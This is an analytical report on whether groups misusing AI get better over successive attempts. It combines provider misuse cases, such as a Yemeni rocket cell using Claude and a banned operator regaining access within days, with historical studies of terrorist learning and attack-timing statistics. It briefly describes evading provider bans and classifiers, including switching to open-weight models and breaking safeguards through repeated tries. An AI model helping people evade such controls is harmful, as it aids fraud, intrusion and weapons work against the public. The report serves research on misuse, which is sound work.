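# How malicious groups learn to exploit AI tools over successive attempts

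## What does it mean for a malicious group to learn?

Malicious use of AI is the deliberate use of an AI model to harm other people, such as for fraud, computer intrusion, covert surveillance or weapons work. Criminals, state services and politically motivated individuals already use AI in these ways, and the companies that run the models find and ban some of them. Whether such users get better at it from one attempt to the next is a question for the study of organizational learning, a field of management research that terrorism scholars began to borrow from in the early 2000s.

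Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two cases that raise this question. In the first, a weapons cell in northern Yemen used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours its members returned to Claude to work out why. In the second, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The operator regained access within days.

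Both returns show persistence but not competence, since people who repeat the same mistake also come back. To conclude that the Yemeni cell had learned, an observer would want to see a later rocket fly better because of something the members had understood about the failure. The observer would also want to know whether the cell would keep that understanding if the engineer who reached it left. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon.

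An attempt is an identifiable effort to use AI for a harmful goal, whether or not it succeeds. A group's learning trajectory is the sequence of changes in its competence over successive attempts.

### Models, providers and accounts

An AI model is a program trained on large amounts of data to produce text, code, images or other output. An AI provider is a company that runs a model and gives users access to it, normally through accounts that the provider can monitor and close. An account does not always correspond to one person or group. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller, and linked nine accounts to a small team of drone developers in Russia.

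An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that 80% of them had misused Claude Code, an agent that can write and run software. Using an agent was therefore normal among these accounts and does not indicate an advanced user.

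Providers defend their models partly with classifiers, automated filters that flag or block harmful requests and answers. A classifier can limit what a user gets without shutting the user out. One researcher outside the United States, who was planning experiments on avian influenza, could pursue the work only on Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked it. (Anthropic does not assert that this researcher meant harm.)

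These controls do not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider seeing how they are used. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. A group that loses its accounts can therefore switch to a slightly less advanced model that the provider cannot monitor. Some groups run their own models without waiting for a ban. For example, a Chinese developer of electronic warfare software ran a model on an internal network while also using Claude.

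Uplift is how much more a person or group achieves with AI than with the other resources available to them. An uplift study, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term, measures this by comparing people who have the model with people who have only a baseline such as ordinary internet access. Learning is different because it is a change in what the same group achieves over time, so a group can have a lot of uplift without learning, or learn a lot without any uplift.

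### Four processes

*Aptitude for Destruction* (Jackson, Baker and colleagues, 2005) divides learning in violent groups into four components: acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing knowledge. The model comes from management research, where Huber had described the same components in *Organizational Learning* (1991). Jackson, Baker and colleagues, who worked for the American research institute RAND, tested the model on five groups, including the Provisional IRA and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

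A group can acquire knowledge from outside by watching other groups, cooperating with them, recruiting an expert or obtaining a technology. It can also draw on what its founders already knew, its own operations and its own experiments. The group interprets this information to decide whether its present method is effective, whether a new one would help and whether to drop an old one. It distributes the result to the members who can use it, though police may intercept what members send one another. It stores the knowledge for later use, at first in people's memories and then in manuals, routines and the structure of the group.

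A hypothetical gang of five uses a chatbot to write fake invoices and sends them to small companies abroad, but hardly anyone pays. One member acquires information by collecting the replies, in which several companies question the same detail. Another member, a former bookkeeper, interprets the replies and works out what is wrong with the invoices. She distributes this knowledge by explaining the fault to the three members who send them. Finally, someone stores it by writing the correction into the instructions that every recruit receives. The order can vary. If the bookkeeper had collected the replies herself, nobody would have needed to pass them to her. But all four processes have to work at some point. If she had kept her explanation to herself, the gang would have gone on sending bad invoices whenever she was away.

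A member can learn something without the group learning it. Purser, Pasmore and Tenkasi (1992) wrote, in a study of product development, that what an individual learns becomes organizational only when others can understand it, share it and build it into their work. The practical test is whether the group does as well after that member leaves. If the bookkeeper leaves and the remaining four fall back to their old results, she had learned but the gang had not.

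How much survives depends on the kind of knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what one person can write down and another can follow, such as the gang's instructions for recruits. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice or by working beside others, and written instructions do not fully convey it.

Models can now do part of this work. The Yemeni cell had one instance of Claude write code, another do research and a third review the code, so some of the interpreting took place inside the tool. A Russian espionage team, also among Anthropic's cases, kept procedures in files that steered Claude through its workflows, and the team's human operator stepped in mainly to refine them. Such files outlast the person who wrote them and arguably store knowledge as well as any manual, although they may lose much of their value if the group loses access to the model.

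Jackson and colleagues count a change as learning only if it lasts, benefits the group, and results at least partly from deliberate action by someone in the group. Outsiders cannot judge whether a change is beneficial without knowing the group's aim. Killing more people per attack, for example, may serve one terrorist group but ruin another that hopes to enter negotiations. Because aims are often unclear in cases of AI misuse, a simpler definition is more workable there. Organizational learning is a lasting change in what a group can do, which the group draws from experience or from others and keeps when individual members leave.

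### Better results without learning

Performance is how well an attempt turns out, and it can improve without any change in the group. For example, the invoice gang might get more companies to pay only because the provider replaced the chatbot's model with a better one. That gain would disappear if the gang had to use the old model again.

Something like this may be happening on a larger scale. Guru and colleagues rated the risk of each of the 832 accounts in their study, and the share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. They describe a drift towards riskier activity "without requiring the actors themselves to become any more skilled". The two halves contain different accounts, so the figures cannot be used to track what any single group learned, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

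A group can also succeed by trying repeatedly, without getting any better. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (2025) summarizes tests in which sophisticated attackers got past a model's safeguards about half the time when they had 10 tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, because 1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. A group that never improved would then succeed at least once in 20 tries about 75% of the time. Real tries are not independent, since people adjust what they do, but the calculation shows that an eventual success is weak evidence of learning. To judge whether a group had learned, a provider would need to know how many failures came before that success and whether fewer came before the next one.

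A group can also learn without getting better results. The gang may write better invoices every month while banks check payments more strictly, so that its income stays flat. Jackson and colleagues would say that a group has learned as soon as it has gained knowledge that could improve its work, even if it has not yet used it. This definition is sensible but hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely see what a group knows. They have to infer it from signs such as a new method, more reliable execution or greater success in avoiding arrest, all of which can have other causes.

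### Four levels of competence

A group that uses AI for harm has to manage several different tasks, and it may be good at some and very bad at others.

| Level of competence | In the invoice gang | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Getting and keeping access to a model | The gang opens accounts and replaces the ones it loses | The provider's checks; the gang's money and caution |
| Getting useful output | The chatbot writes an invoice that a bookkeeper would accept | The model and its safeguards; the user's ability to judge an answer |
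| Building that output into an operation | The invoices reach suitable companies and the gang can receive payment | People, equipment and coordination |
| Causing the intended effect | Companies pay, and the gang keeps the money | The target's defenses; the response of banks and police |

A group can improve at one level without improving at the next, because the obstacles differ. The platform operator who returned within days of a ban was evidently skilled at gaining access, but that skill is unrelated to virology. The Yemeni cell got a good deal of working software from Claude and integrated it well enough to launch something, but the launch seems to have failed.

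The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied are unevenly spread across the levels. Of these, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop tools such as malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a network they had already entered. Most of them may never have got beyond preparation, but the data are also consistent with their carrying out the later stages by hand or with other software, where Anthropic could not see them. In general, a provider's records are much better evidence about access and output than about operations and effects.

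A group that uses AI to produce much more may still not carry out more attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports how experts expected AI to change the number of attacks each attacker attempts in a year. Some pointed to faster research and troubleshooting, which should allow more attacks. Others replied that every additional attack risks detection and needs its own infrastructure, and that somebody still has to check the model's output. For weaker models, the experts moderately agreed that the gains would be real but limited. For the most capable ones, they disagreed fundamentally about whether technical speed or the need to stay hidden would set the limit.

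A group can also regress on one level but not on the others. A ban removes access, but the group keeps the code it has obtained and what its members have learned. By the time Anthropic closed the Yemeni accounts, the cell had built a simulation toolkit that ran offline without Claude.

### Whose learning is at issue

Terrorist groups use or threaten violence to coerce an audience beyond their immediate victims, for political or social ends. They work in secret, which limits whom they can ask for help and how freely members can talk to one another. They also get poor feedback, because a group can count casualties but may not know for years whether an attack brought its political goal any closer.

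Criminals mostly want money, so they find out quickly and unambiguously whether an attack worked, because the victim either pays or doesn't. They can also work in similar ways without shared leadership. Anthropic disrupted several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it, and found that they ran their own separate tools but followed much the same approach. In such a network, it is difficult to say who belongs to the group that might be learning.

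State-linked teams want intelligence, influence or control over critics, and they have salaries, time and institutional backing. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which reviews abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lists covert influence campaigns and malicious software development among their uses of AI. It also finds that attackers of all kinds have mostly used models to speed up work they already did, and only rarely for new kinds of attack. Faster work can still have a considerable effect on staffing. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), an intelligence office for religious affairs in China went from many teams of analysts to a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. The output figure doesn't show how much of that gain came from the office's learning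 and how much came from the assistant itself.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the four-process model fits lone attackers badly, because a person acting alone must still learn but has nobody to distribute knowledge to and no organizational memory. In 2005 the lack of an organization looked like a serious handicap, but AI has reduced it. In one of Anthropic's recent cases, a politically motivated hacker used stolen access to AI models to keep up a campaign against several victims. A year earlier, a campaign of that kind would have required many skilled operators. Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. A polished operation may come from an experienced team or from one person making a first attempt with a capable agent.

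## How did terrorist and criminal groups learn before AI?

Before capable AI models existed, a violent group that wanted to improve had to rely on its own members or on willing allies and suppliers. Many groups never improved. Those that did usually needed years, and some of their members died or went to prison in the process.

RAND's researchers chose five very different groups that had a reputation for innovation. Besides the Provisional IRA and Aum Shinrikyo, they studied Hizballah, a Lebanese Shi'ite movement backed by Iran; Jemaah Islamiyah, a Southeast Asian Islamist network with ties to al Qaeda; and the radical environmentalists who act under the names Earth Liberation Front and Animal Liberation Front. The researchers used published accounts and interviews with academics, police and intelligence officers who knew the groups.

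| Group | Main sources of skill | Example of improvement | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional IRA | Its own engineers and long practice | Fewer members died handling their own bombs | Local units sometimes undercut the leadership's strategy |
| Hizballah | Arms and training from Iran and Syria | Specialized units for particular tasks | Foreign instruction did not always suit small units |
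| Jemaah Islamiyah | Al Qaeda and a few experienced bomb-makers | More reliable bombs after a failed operation in 2000 | Few operations to learn from |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Scientifically educated members and published research | Chemical attacks that killed, after biological ones that did not | Little practical skill with living organisms |
| Radical environmentalists | Public manuals and activist gatherings | A shift to targets that attracted more attention | No organization through which to pass on difficult skills |

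The researchers left out groups that learned poorly, so their comparison cannot show how often violent groups learn. It also cannot prove that any trait the five groups share made them learn, since groups that failed to learn may have had the same trait.

### The Provisional IRA

From 1969 until its 1997 ceasefire, the Provisional IRA fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. Early in that campaign, its own bombs killed more of its members than the British Army did. Later it lost far fewer members per bombing, which RAND attributes to better design and handling. Part of the drop may have occurred because the most careless bomb-makers tended to die first. But the group also introduced standard components with built-in safety features, which would have protected even members who had learned nothing from earlier accidents.

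The IRA's mortars improved in a similar way. When the army fortified its bases, the IRA could no longer attack them easily with the weapons it had, so it began to build mortars, reportedly with the help of military reference books. Shells from the first ones landed in residential areas and schools, many failed to explode, and some blew up in the tube and killed the crew. The group's engineers watched what happened, changed the design and tried again. In November 1984 the IRA fired a single mortar at a base. An analyst who looked only at the damage would have thought the attack unimportant, but it may have been a rehearsal. Three months later the IRA fired nine mortars at the police station in Newry and killed nine officers.

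The IRA also kept this skill after losing the man most responsible for it. The authorities captured Gabriel Cleary, its director of engineering, in 1987, but the group went on introducing more effective mortars during his five years in prison, so other members must have known enough to continue. Its anti-aircraft missile project, by contrast, depended on an American engineer, whom the police found by tracing electronic components. His arrest ended the project, and the IRA lost his early results. By the definition of organizational learning used here, the IRA had learned to make mortars but not missiles.

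The security forces adapted too. They found ways to stop remotely detonated bombs, the IRA changed its devices, and this cycle repeated several more times. To protect itself from informers, the IRA reorganized its fairly open structure into small cells whose members were supposed to have little contact with one another. It never quite completed the change, because some skills still had to pass from person to person.

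None of this made the group's strategy coherent. Local units had considerable freedom to try new kinds of attack, and the leadership could adopt whatever worked. But units also used that freedom to carry out attacks while the leadership was negotiating, which sabotaged the talks.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had advantages that the IRA lacked. It grew out of a yoga studio run by Shoko Asahara, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, offices in three other countries and millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the cult's weapons programs with help from its former leaders, some of whom were on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of their research project, summarizes their findings on the biological program in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

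Asahara ordered his followers to acquire a biological agent after the cult's humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections. They produced an estimated 450 metric tons of liquid. Mice exposed to it showed no ill effects, and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but did not become sick. The cult still sprayed it near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and other places, but nobody seems to have fallen ill or noticed the spraying.

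Later that year, police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. In 1992 it started again with a different agent, which it released the following year without hurting anyone. It then went back to the first agent and failed again. Bleek thinks Aum most likely failed because it never had a dangerous form of either organism, although it made several other mistakes that might have been enough to cause these failures.

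Money could not solve this problem, because the cult was bad at interpreting its own results. Its tests on mice had given the correct result in 1990, yet in 1993 it again began mass production without evidence that its starting material was harmful. The head of the program had studied virology at doctoral level but had little practical experience with bacteria. RAND's researchers were surprised that Aum did not use its extensive connections in Russia to look for experienced weapons scientists. Members apparently wanted to work everything out for themselves.

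Asahara concluded from these failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his away from more effective weapons. Aum turned instead to chemical weapons, which it had been working on in parallel. In 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in an attempt to kill the judges in a commercial dispute. The judges survived, but the wind shifted and eight people died in a nearby apartment building, according to Fox News. Aum's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen.

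Aum abandoned a method that had failed, which is some evidence that it learned. But it had started the chemical work before it gave up on the biological work, and much of its eventual success came from having a second program to fall back on. The later biological attempts show little sign of improvement over the first.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that biological weapons may be much harder for terrorists to make than many people had claimed, since even a group as rich and motivated as Aum failed. Bleek agrees that the task is difficult, but he attributes much of the failure to bungling that a more careful group might avoid. Danzig and colleagues, whose conclusions Wittes reprinted on the website Lawfare, drew the more alarming lesson that failures may be "less a source of comfort than a warning", since persistent groups can eventually succeed. Danzig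 compared the danger to Russian roulette, in which a player can pull the trigger several times before the gun fires.

The comparison fits a group that has some chance of success on every attempt, so it does not fit Aum's biological program very well. A group that starts with harmless material will fail however often it tries. Aum's persistence was dangerous because the cult was willing to try a different method.

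### Drug traffickers and the police

In *From Pablo to Osama* (2007), the political scientist Michael Kenney describes how Colombian drug traffickers and the police who pursued them learned from each other. He calls this process competitive adaptation, in which each side keeps making part of what the other knows obsolete. When police discover a smuggling route, the traffickers who lose a shipment change their route or how they hide the drugs. The police then need new informants or seizures to find out what has changed.

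The police have far more money than traffickers and can arrest them, but traffickers usually have fewer layers of management and do not need to follow legal procedure or wait for a budget. When one trafficker is arrested, others can also learn how the police caught their colleague, because prosecutors have to disclose much of their evidence to the defense.

Colombian police killed Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993, and arrested the main leaders of the rival Cali cartel over the next few years. Both organizations collapsed, but cocaine exports continued. Smaller and less conspicuous networks took over, some of which included people who had worked for the cartels.

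It is hard to say who had learned in this case. The cartels lost whatever skill was built into their organizations, although some of it survived in people who moved to other networks. Police pressure also tends to remove careless traffickers first, so those who remain are more capable on average even if none of them has improved. Someone looking only at the trade as a whole could easily mistake this selection for learning.

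### How skills pass between groups

The easiest way to learn from another group is to watch it, but an outsider sees the results of an attack and little of the preparation. Weapons and manuals provide more information and are fairly easy to hand over, but groups usually have to learn practical skills in person from people who have them.

Hizballah's experience with anti-tank missiles shows that outside training may not suit the group that receives it. In the late 1990s, Hizballah's state sponsors supplied the missiles along with training. According to RAND, the training reflected the doctrine of regular armies, whose large units can defend themselves after firing. A small Hizballah team using the same tactics would have been easy to destroy in a counterattack, so the group had to work out its own.

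Iran's training in intelligence work was probably more valuable, because it taught Hizballah to gather information for itself. Sponsors also saved Hizballah effort. When enemies jammed its radio detonators, it got better ones from abroad and could spend the time learning something else, while the IRA had to put its own engineers to work on the same problem.

Kim Cragin and three colleagues at RAND examined such exchanges in *Sharing the Dragon's Teeth* (2007), using cases from the southern Philippines, the Palestinian territories and Colombia. In the Philippines, Jemaah Islamiyah trained in camps on territory held by a local insurgent group, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, where students could live beside their instructors. Israel inadvertently gave Palestinian militants a similar opportunity in December 1992, when it expelled about 400 members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad to southern Lebanon,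 where Hizballah had months to get to know them.

The Colombian case is less clear. In August 2001 police in Bogotá arrested three Irish republicans who had spent several weeks in territory held by the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army. Prosecutors accused them of teaching the guerrillas to use explosives, which the men denied. One court acquitted them of that charge, but a higher court convicted them. A year after the arrests, the FARC fired mortars at the presidential palace during the inauguration of Álvaro Uribe, and some of the shells missed and fell on a poor neighborhood nearby. The FARC had built mortars before the Irishmen arrived, so the attack does not prove that they taught it anything.

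Skills can also pass from ordinary crime to terrorism. Kenney's later article *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice, 2010) gives the example of the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Several of the men behind the attack were experienced drug dealers. One of them, Jamal Ahmidan, had smuggled hashish and Ecstasy, and a contact from the drug trade led him to a former miner who could get explosives. The plotters had recruited people who already knew how to deal with criminal suppliers, so they did not have to learn this themselves.

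### The Islamic State's drones

The jihadist group Islamic State could buy drones from hobby suppliers, so it didn't need a state sponsor to get them. Around 2014 it used small commercial drones mainly to film and to observe its enemies. By late 2016 it was dropping small munitions from them, and during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul it did so often enough to disrupt the government's advance. General Raymond Thomas, then the commander of American special operations forces, said about 70 drones were in the air on one day.

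Some of this came from the product itself, because manufacturers had spent years making drones stable and easy to fly. The Islamic State itself found suppliers, adapted the drones and organized people to use them. Researchers at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center studied documents from Mosul that included standard forms on which drone crews had to record the purpose of each flight and whether it had succeeded. A group that collects such reports can compare flights by different crews and keep the information when a pilot dies.

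The program also outlasted one of its central figures. An American air strike killed Siful Sujan, who had helped run the group's purchasing network, in December 2015, but the group used armed drones most intensively more than a year later. Attacks became much less frequent after the Islamic State lost Mosul in July 2017 and its opponents got better at jamming and shooting down drones. The surviving members may have known as much as before, but they no longer had the workshops, supplies or territory.

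### What helps a group to learn

A safe place to experiment seems to make a large difference. RAND's researchers saw a divide between groups that could test ideas away from direct pressure and groups that could not. The IRA tried out weapons in remote areas, and Hizballah had the protection of friendly states. Aum's religious status made the Japanese police reluctant to investigate it, but the group still failed with biological weapons despite years of relative safety, so safety alone is not enough.

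Members who stay in a group for years can build on what they have done before. The IRA's unit in South Armagh, on the border with the Irish Republic, kept many of the same members for years. It made fewer mistakes than other units, lost fewer people to arrest and often introduced new weapons that the rest of the organization later adopted. Avoiding arrest may also have helped the unit keep its members.

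Groups also need leaders who tolerate failure. When an IRA unit's experiment went wrong, the central leadership was more likely to defend it than to punish the people involved. This kept units willing to experiment, although their mistakes sometimes harmed civilians.

None of this helps much without feedback. On Christmas Eve 2000, Jemaah Islamiyah planted 38 bombs at churches across Indonesia, and almost half failed to explode. Such a failure is hard to overlook. The group reviewed its operations to learn from them, and it later made much more reliable bombs. In 2002 it attacked two nightclubs in Bali and killed 202 people. Feedback is often less clear. A group may read in a newspaper how far its rocket flew, but an explosion destroys most of the evidence about how well a bomb worked.

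A group's size and money matter less directly. RAND discusses both, along with group structure, communications and access to outside experts, but did not try to measure how much each factor contributes. It studied only five groups, which is too few to measure this well.

### What gets in the way

Many groups do not last long enough to learn. The Tupac Katari Guerrilla Army in Bolivia had about 100 members and was active for only two years because it could not continue after the authorities captured its leaders. Others carried out a handful of attacks and disappeared. Groups that last longer can also fail to learn. The Catalan group Terra Lliure existed for about 20 years and never found a way to win much support among the people it claimed to represent.

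Secrecy is a persistent problem because the measures that keep a group safe also keep its members from learning from one another. In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues that leaders need reports and financial records to control what their members do, but that the police might find any document or message. Learning involves the same trade-off, since a written account of a failed operation could help another cell avoid the mistake but could also be used to convict the people it names.

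Patrizio Peci, a leader of Italy's Red Brigades, recalled that when the group was small, members discussed everything, including the mistakes that had led to their comrades' arrest. As the group grew and split into compartments, he said, general discussion became almost impossible and people did more or less as they liked.

Even practice is risky because it can attract attention. The National Institute of Justice article explains that some training courses therefore did not let students fire weapons or set off explosives until the last day. The students went home having barely practiced what they were taught, and their inexperience led to mistakes that gave alert police officers another chance to catch them.

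Finally, a group may see no need to learn if there are plenty of unprotected targets and familiar methods still work. The radical environmentalists mostly kept to vandalism and arson, which an inexperienced supporter could carry out after reading a manual. This suited a movement in which strangers acted on their own, but it meant they rarely acquired more difficult skills. Some IRA units also chose targets almost entirely because they were vulnerable.

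### Are most terrorists incompetent?

Daniel Byman and Christine Fair argued in *The Atlantic* in 2010 that the public thinks most terrorists are far more capable than they are. Their examples included Afghan suicide bombers, about half of whom killed only themselves. Educated attackers fail too. Medical doctors were behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007. The men who killed 52 people on London's transport system in 2005 included petty criminals.

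The usual reply is that the few groups that survive and improve are more worrying than the typical group, because they can do a great deal of harm. Arrests and accidents eliminate many of the incompetent ones. Both views can be true, since a description of how most groups perform can hide a small number of exceptions. RAND therefore advises governments to concentrate on groups that learn well, because fairly modest measures may be enough to stop the rest.

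That advice works only if someone can tell the groups apart in time, which is not easy when a capable group has failed in public. In 1993, neighbors of an Aum building complained about a foul smell and a gelatinous substance falling nearby. The police collected samples, but Bleek notes that nobody tested them until after the Tokyo subway attack.

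## How can learning be told apart from growth or better tools?

Analysts can rarely see how a violent group trains or plans, but they can usually find out when it attacked, because newspapers and casualty lists record the dates. If the gaps between attacks keep shrinking, the group may be learning, or it may have recruited more people or bought better equipment.

### The progress curve

A progress curve is a formula for how the time, cost or error of a task falls as the number of completed attempts rises. It comes from manufacturing. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) traces it to Wright's work on airplanes, whose cost fell by about 20% each time total production doubled. For attacks, the usual form is

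T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

where T(n) is the interval before the nth attack and b is the rate of improvement. The count starts at zero with the group's very first attack, so T(1) is the wait between the first two. If b is zero, the intervals stay the same. The larger b is, the faster they shrink, and a negative b means that they get longer.

Suppose T(1) is 64 days and b is 0.5. The interval before the nth attack is then 64/√n days, which is about 45 days before the 2nd attack, 32 before the 4th and 16 before the 16th. The group has to carry out four times as many attacks to halve the interval. The 16 intervals add up to about 14 months, and the first four take up almost six of those months.

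The formula contains only dates and a count of attacks, with no term for knowledge, even though b is called the rate of improvement.

### Fatal days in Afghanistan and Iraq

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Patterns in Escalations in Insurgent and Terrorist Activity*, applied the curve to insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq and to terrorist groups elsewhere. Their preprint, *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011), describes the method for the two wars. They took the dates of military deaths from the public website iCasualties and marked each province's "fatal days", on which hostile action killed at least one coalition soldier. They ignored attacks that killed no soldiers because these happened almost every day, so the intervals between them had no room to shrink.

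The values of b for Afghan provinces were scattered around 0.5, with a few above 1. Provinces with a longer first interval had a higher b, and a straight line, b = 0.91 × log₁₀T(1) − 1.25, accounted for about 90% of the variation. By this rule, a province whose first two fatal days were 100 days apart would have a b of 0.57, and its next two intervals would be about 67 and 53 days. Johnson and colleagues used the first interval alone to forecast fatal days years ahead, and even their worst forecast had the right order of magnitude. Brian Tivnan, one of the researchers, said in the University of Vermont's *When blue king fights red queen* that the method describes the trajectory of many attacks much better than the date of any single attack.

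Some of this regularity may be a mathematical artifact. If most provinces end up with a similar pace of attacks, a province that started with an unusually long gap between attacks has to show a steeper fall in that gap, whatever the insurgents there did.

Johnson and colleagues explained the curve with the Red Queen from *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. The insurgents are the Red Queen, and the coalition is a Blue King who tries to keep up. The larger the insurgents' lead, the more often fatal days occur. The researchers modeled changes in the lead as coin tosses, where heads adds one step and tails removes one. After n tosses, the typical distance from the start is √n steps. If the rate of attacks grows as √n, the interval between them shrinks as 1/√n, which is the progress curve with b = 0.5. The value of b is 1 if the coalition never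 responds, because the lead then grows by one step every time, and close to 0 if the coalition matches nearly every advance.

This derivation doesn't require the insurgents to learn anything, because each coin toss is independent of the last. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is the same whether a lead comes from luck or clever tactics. Clauset and Gleditsch object that the theory never specifies how real events move the lead up or down, which makes it hard to test.

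In Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, Johnson summed up the result as "practice makes perfect". A few months later, in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events*, Johnson (2011) described the evidence more accurately. He rejected the suggestion that the analysis depended on learning, and wrote that the intervals might shrink because the insurgents had learned something or had more fighters, or because the coalition had changed its behavior or had fewer soldiers.

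The data have gaps too. *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, pointed out that the study counted about 440 fatal bombings in Afghanistan, while coalition records listed at least 21,000 bombs that had exploded or that troops had found. The post implied that the war data covered only bombs, but the preprint also analyzes deaths from all hostile action. Even in that broader data, whether soldiers die on a given day depends on their armor and patrol routes as well as on the attackers' skill.

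In Iraq, the intervals began to lengthen around the time of the American troop surge. The insurgents presumably still knew how to make bombs, so a falling b can mislead an analyst as easily as a rising one.

### The same curve without learning

Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, found a similar acceleration in a far wider range of groups and attributed it to recruitment. They used a database that linked 10,335 terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2008 to 910 organizations. They put each organization's attacks in order and merged those that fell on the same day. They then compared organizations at the same point in their histories, such as one group's 12th attack in 1975 with another's 12th in 2003.

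The median interval was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its 12th and 21 days after its 25th. Groups that reached 12 attacks typically took 4.4 years. Clauset and Gleditsch estimated b at 1.0, with a standard error of 0.1, which would mean that the typical interval halves whenever the number of attacks doubles. The medians fall more slowly, with b closer to 0.5. The higher estimate comes from a statistical model that uses the whole spread of intervals and allows for the database's inability to show gaps shorter than a day.

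Terrorist groups' attacks did not become deadlier as the groups gained experience. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 attacks killed 5.1. Experienced groups killed more people overall because they attacked more often. This is only weak evidence against the idea that practice makes terrorists better at killing, because many groups do not try to kill as many people as they can. The Basque separatist group ETA, for example, killed nobody in 84% of its recorded attacks.

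Clauset and Gleditsch attribute the acceleration to recruitment. A small cell carries out an attack, the publicity attracts recruits, and the recruits form new cells that prepare their own attacks at the same time. Each cell still takes as long as before to prepare an attack. In their computer simulation, every attack brings in the same number of recruits, so the number of cells grows in proportion to the number of attacks. The simulated groups follow the progress curve with b = 1, even though no cell gets faster.

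Slower growth in the number of cells gives the curve from the earlier example. One group might be a single cell that learns from every attack. In a second group, nobody learns and each cell always needs 64 days per attack, but the number of cells grows as the square root of n. If the cells space their attacks evenly, the second group attacks every 64/4 = 16 days when it has four cells.

| Attack | Interval before it | Group that learns | Group that grows |
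|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 64 days | 1 cell, 64 days per attack | 1 cell, 64 days per attack |
| 4th | 32 days | 1 cell, 32 days per attack | 2 cells, 64 days per attack each |
| 9th | 21 days | 1 cell, 21 days per attack | 3 cells, 64 days per attack each |
| 16th | 16 days | 1 cell, 16 days per attack | 4 cells, 64 days per attack each |

The interval is 64/√n in both groups, so more dates would not help an analyst tell them apart. The analyst would have to know how many cells each group had, or follow one cell over time.

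Clauset and Gleditsch had expert estimates of the largest membership that each group reached between 1998 and 2005, in broad bands such as 100 to 1,000 people. Among the 80 groups with enough data, larger ones tended to have shorter minimum intervals between attacks. But one figure per group cannot show whether the group grew before it sped up. The cause could also run the other way, if people prefer to join groups that have become good at attacking.

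Johnson objected that nobody has reliable counts of insurgents in each Afghan province, and that even estimates for the Taliban as a whole are very crude. He added that more insurgents would not produce more fatal days if the soldiers never left their bases.

Clauset and Gleditsch also argue that learning must have mattered less than growth, because learning on top of steady growth should push b above 1. That follows only if a constant share of recruits goes into fighting cells. If a growing share of members worked in politics or fundraising instead, growth alone would give a b below 1, and learning could raise it to 1. A b of 1 is therefore compatible with a fair amount of learning.

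Their explanation assumes that people have to plan every attack. In 2012 they thought this would hold even for cyberterrorism unless general artificial intelligence advanced. AI agents can now do much of the work in a computer intrusion, so one person running four agents in parallel could produce the same curve as a group with four cells, without recruiting anyone or learning anything new.

### Better tools

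Economists who study energy technology have a similar problem. A technology may get cheaper because manufacturers gain experience or because laboratories improve the design. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* warns that a learning curve based only on cumulative production attributes all the savings from laboratory research to manufacturers' experience. The remedy is to add a separate term for research. This works best when research budgets and production change at different times, since otherwise nobody can tell their effects apart.

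AI models improve so quickly that it is easy to make the same mistake with misuse. Suppose a group needs 16 tries to get a usable result in its first project and only 8 in its fourth. On the progress curve, b is then 0.5. But if the provider released a better model between those projects, and complete beginners also need half as many tries with it, the new model explains the whole improvement and b is zero.

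More money can have the same effect as a better AI model. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) also finds power-law patterns in the timing of drone strikes, and models them as the result of funding, time and other resources building up over the campaign. A criminal group that reinvests its profits in more accounts and computing power might follow a similar curve.

### Who drops out, what they attack and who is watching

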